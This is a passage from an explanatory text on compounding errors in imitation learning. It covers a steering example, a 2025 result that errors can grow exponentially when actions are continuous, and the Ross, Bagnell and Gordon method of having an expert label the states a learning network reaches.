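In the last column, distance soon grows almost exponentially with time, and so does the steering error. A plot of the error against time would therefore suggest an exponential law, even though the error grows only linearly with distance. The growth can't continue for long in practice, since the car would leave the road well before step 100.

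*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps even if the expert and the system being controlled are both stable, meaning that deviations would die out under the expert's control. This is likely because an expert who rarely deviates gives the network few examples of how to recover, so the network may learn a response that makes deviations larger. The result applies to continuous actions, such as steering angles, where a network can almost never match the expert exactly. When a system chooses from a fixed set of tokens, as a language model does, errors grow at most polynomially, as in Ross and Bagnell's bound.

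The loop therefore breaks if the network learns to correct its deviations. In 2011, Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed letting the network drive while the expert labels the correct action in the situations the network reaches, then adding those examples to the training data. This teaches the network what to do after its own mistakes. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* shows that sufficiently varied demonstrations can also prevent compounding errors without further help from the expert, and gives evidence that more sophisticated ways of representing the network's choices reduce these errors. But the paper also proves that if the system itself is unstable, so that deviations can grow on their own, no method can rule out exponential compounding without interacting with the system during training.
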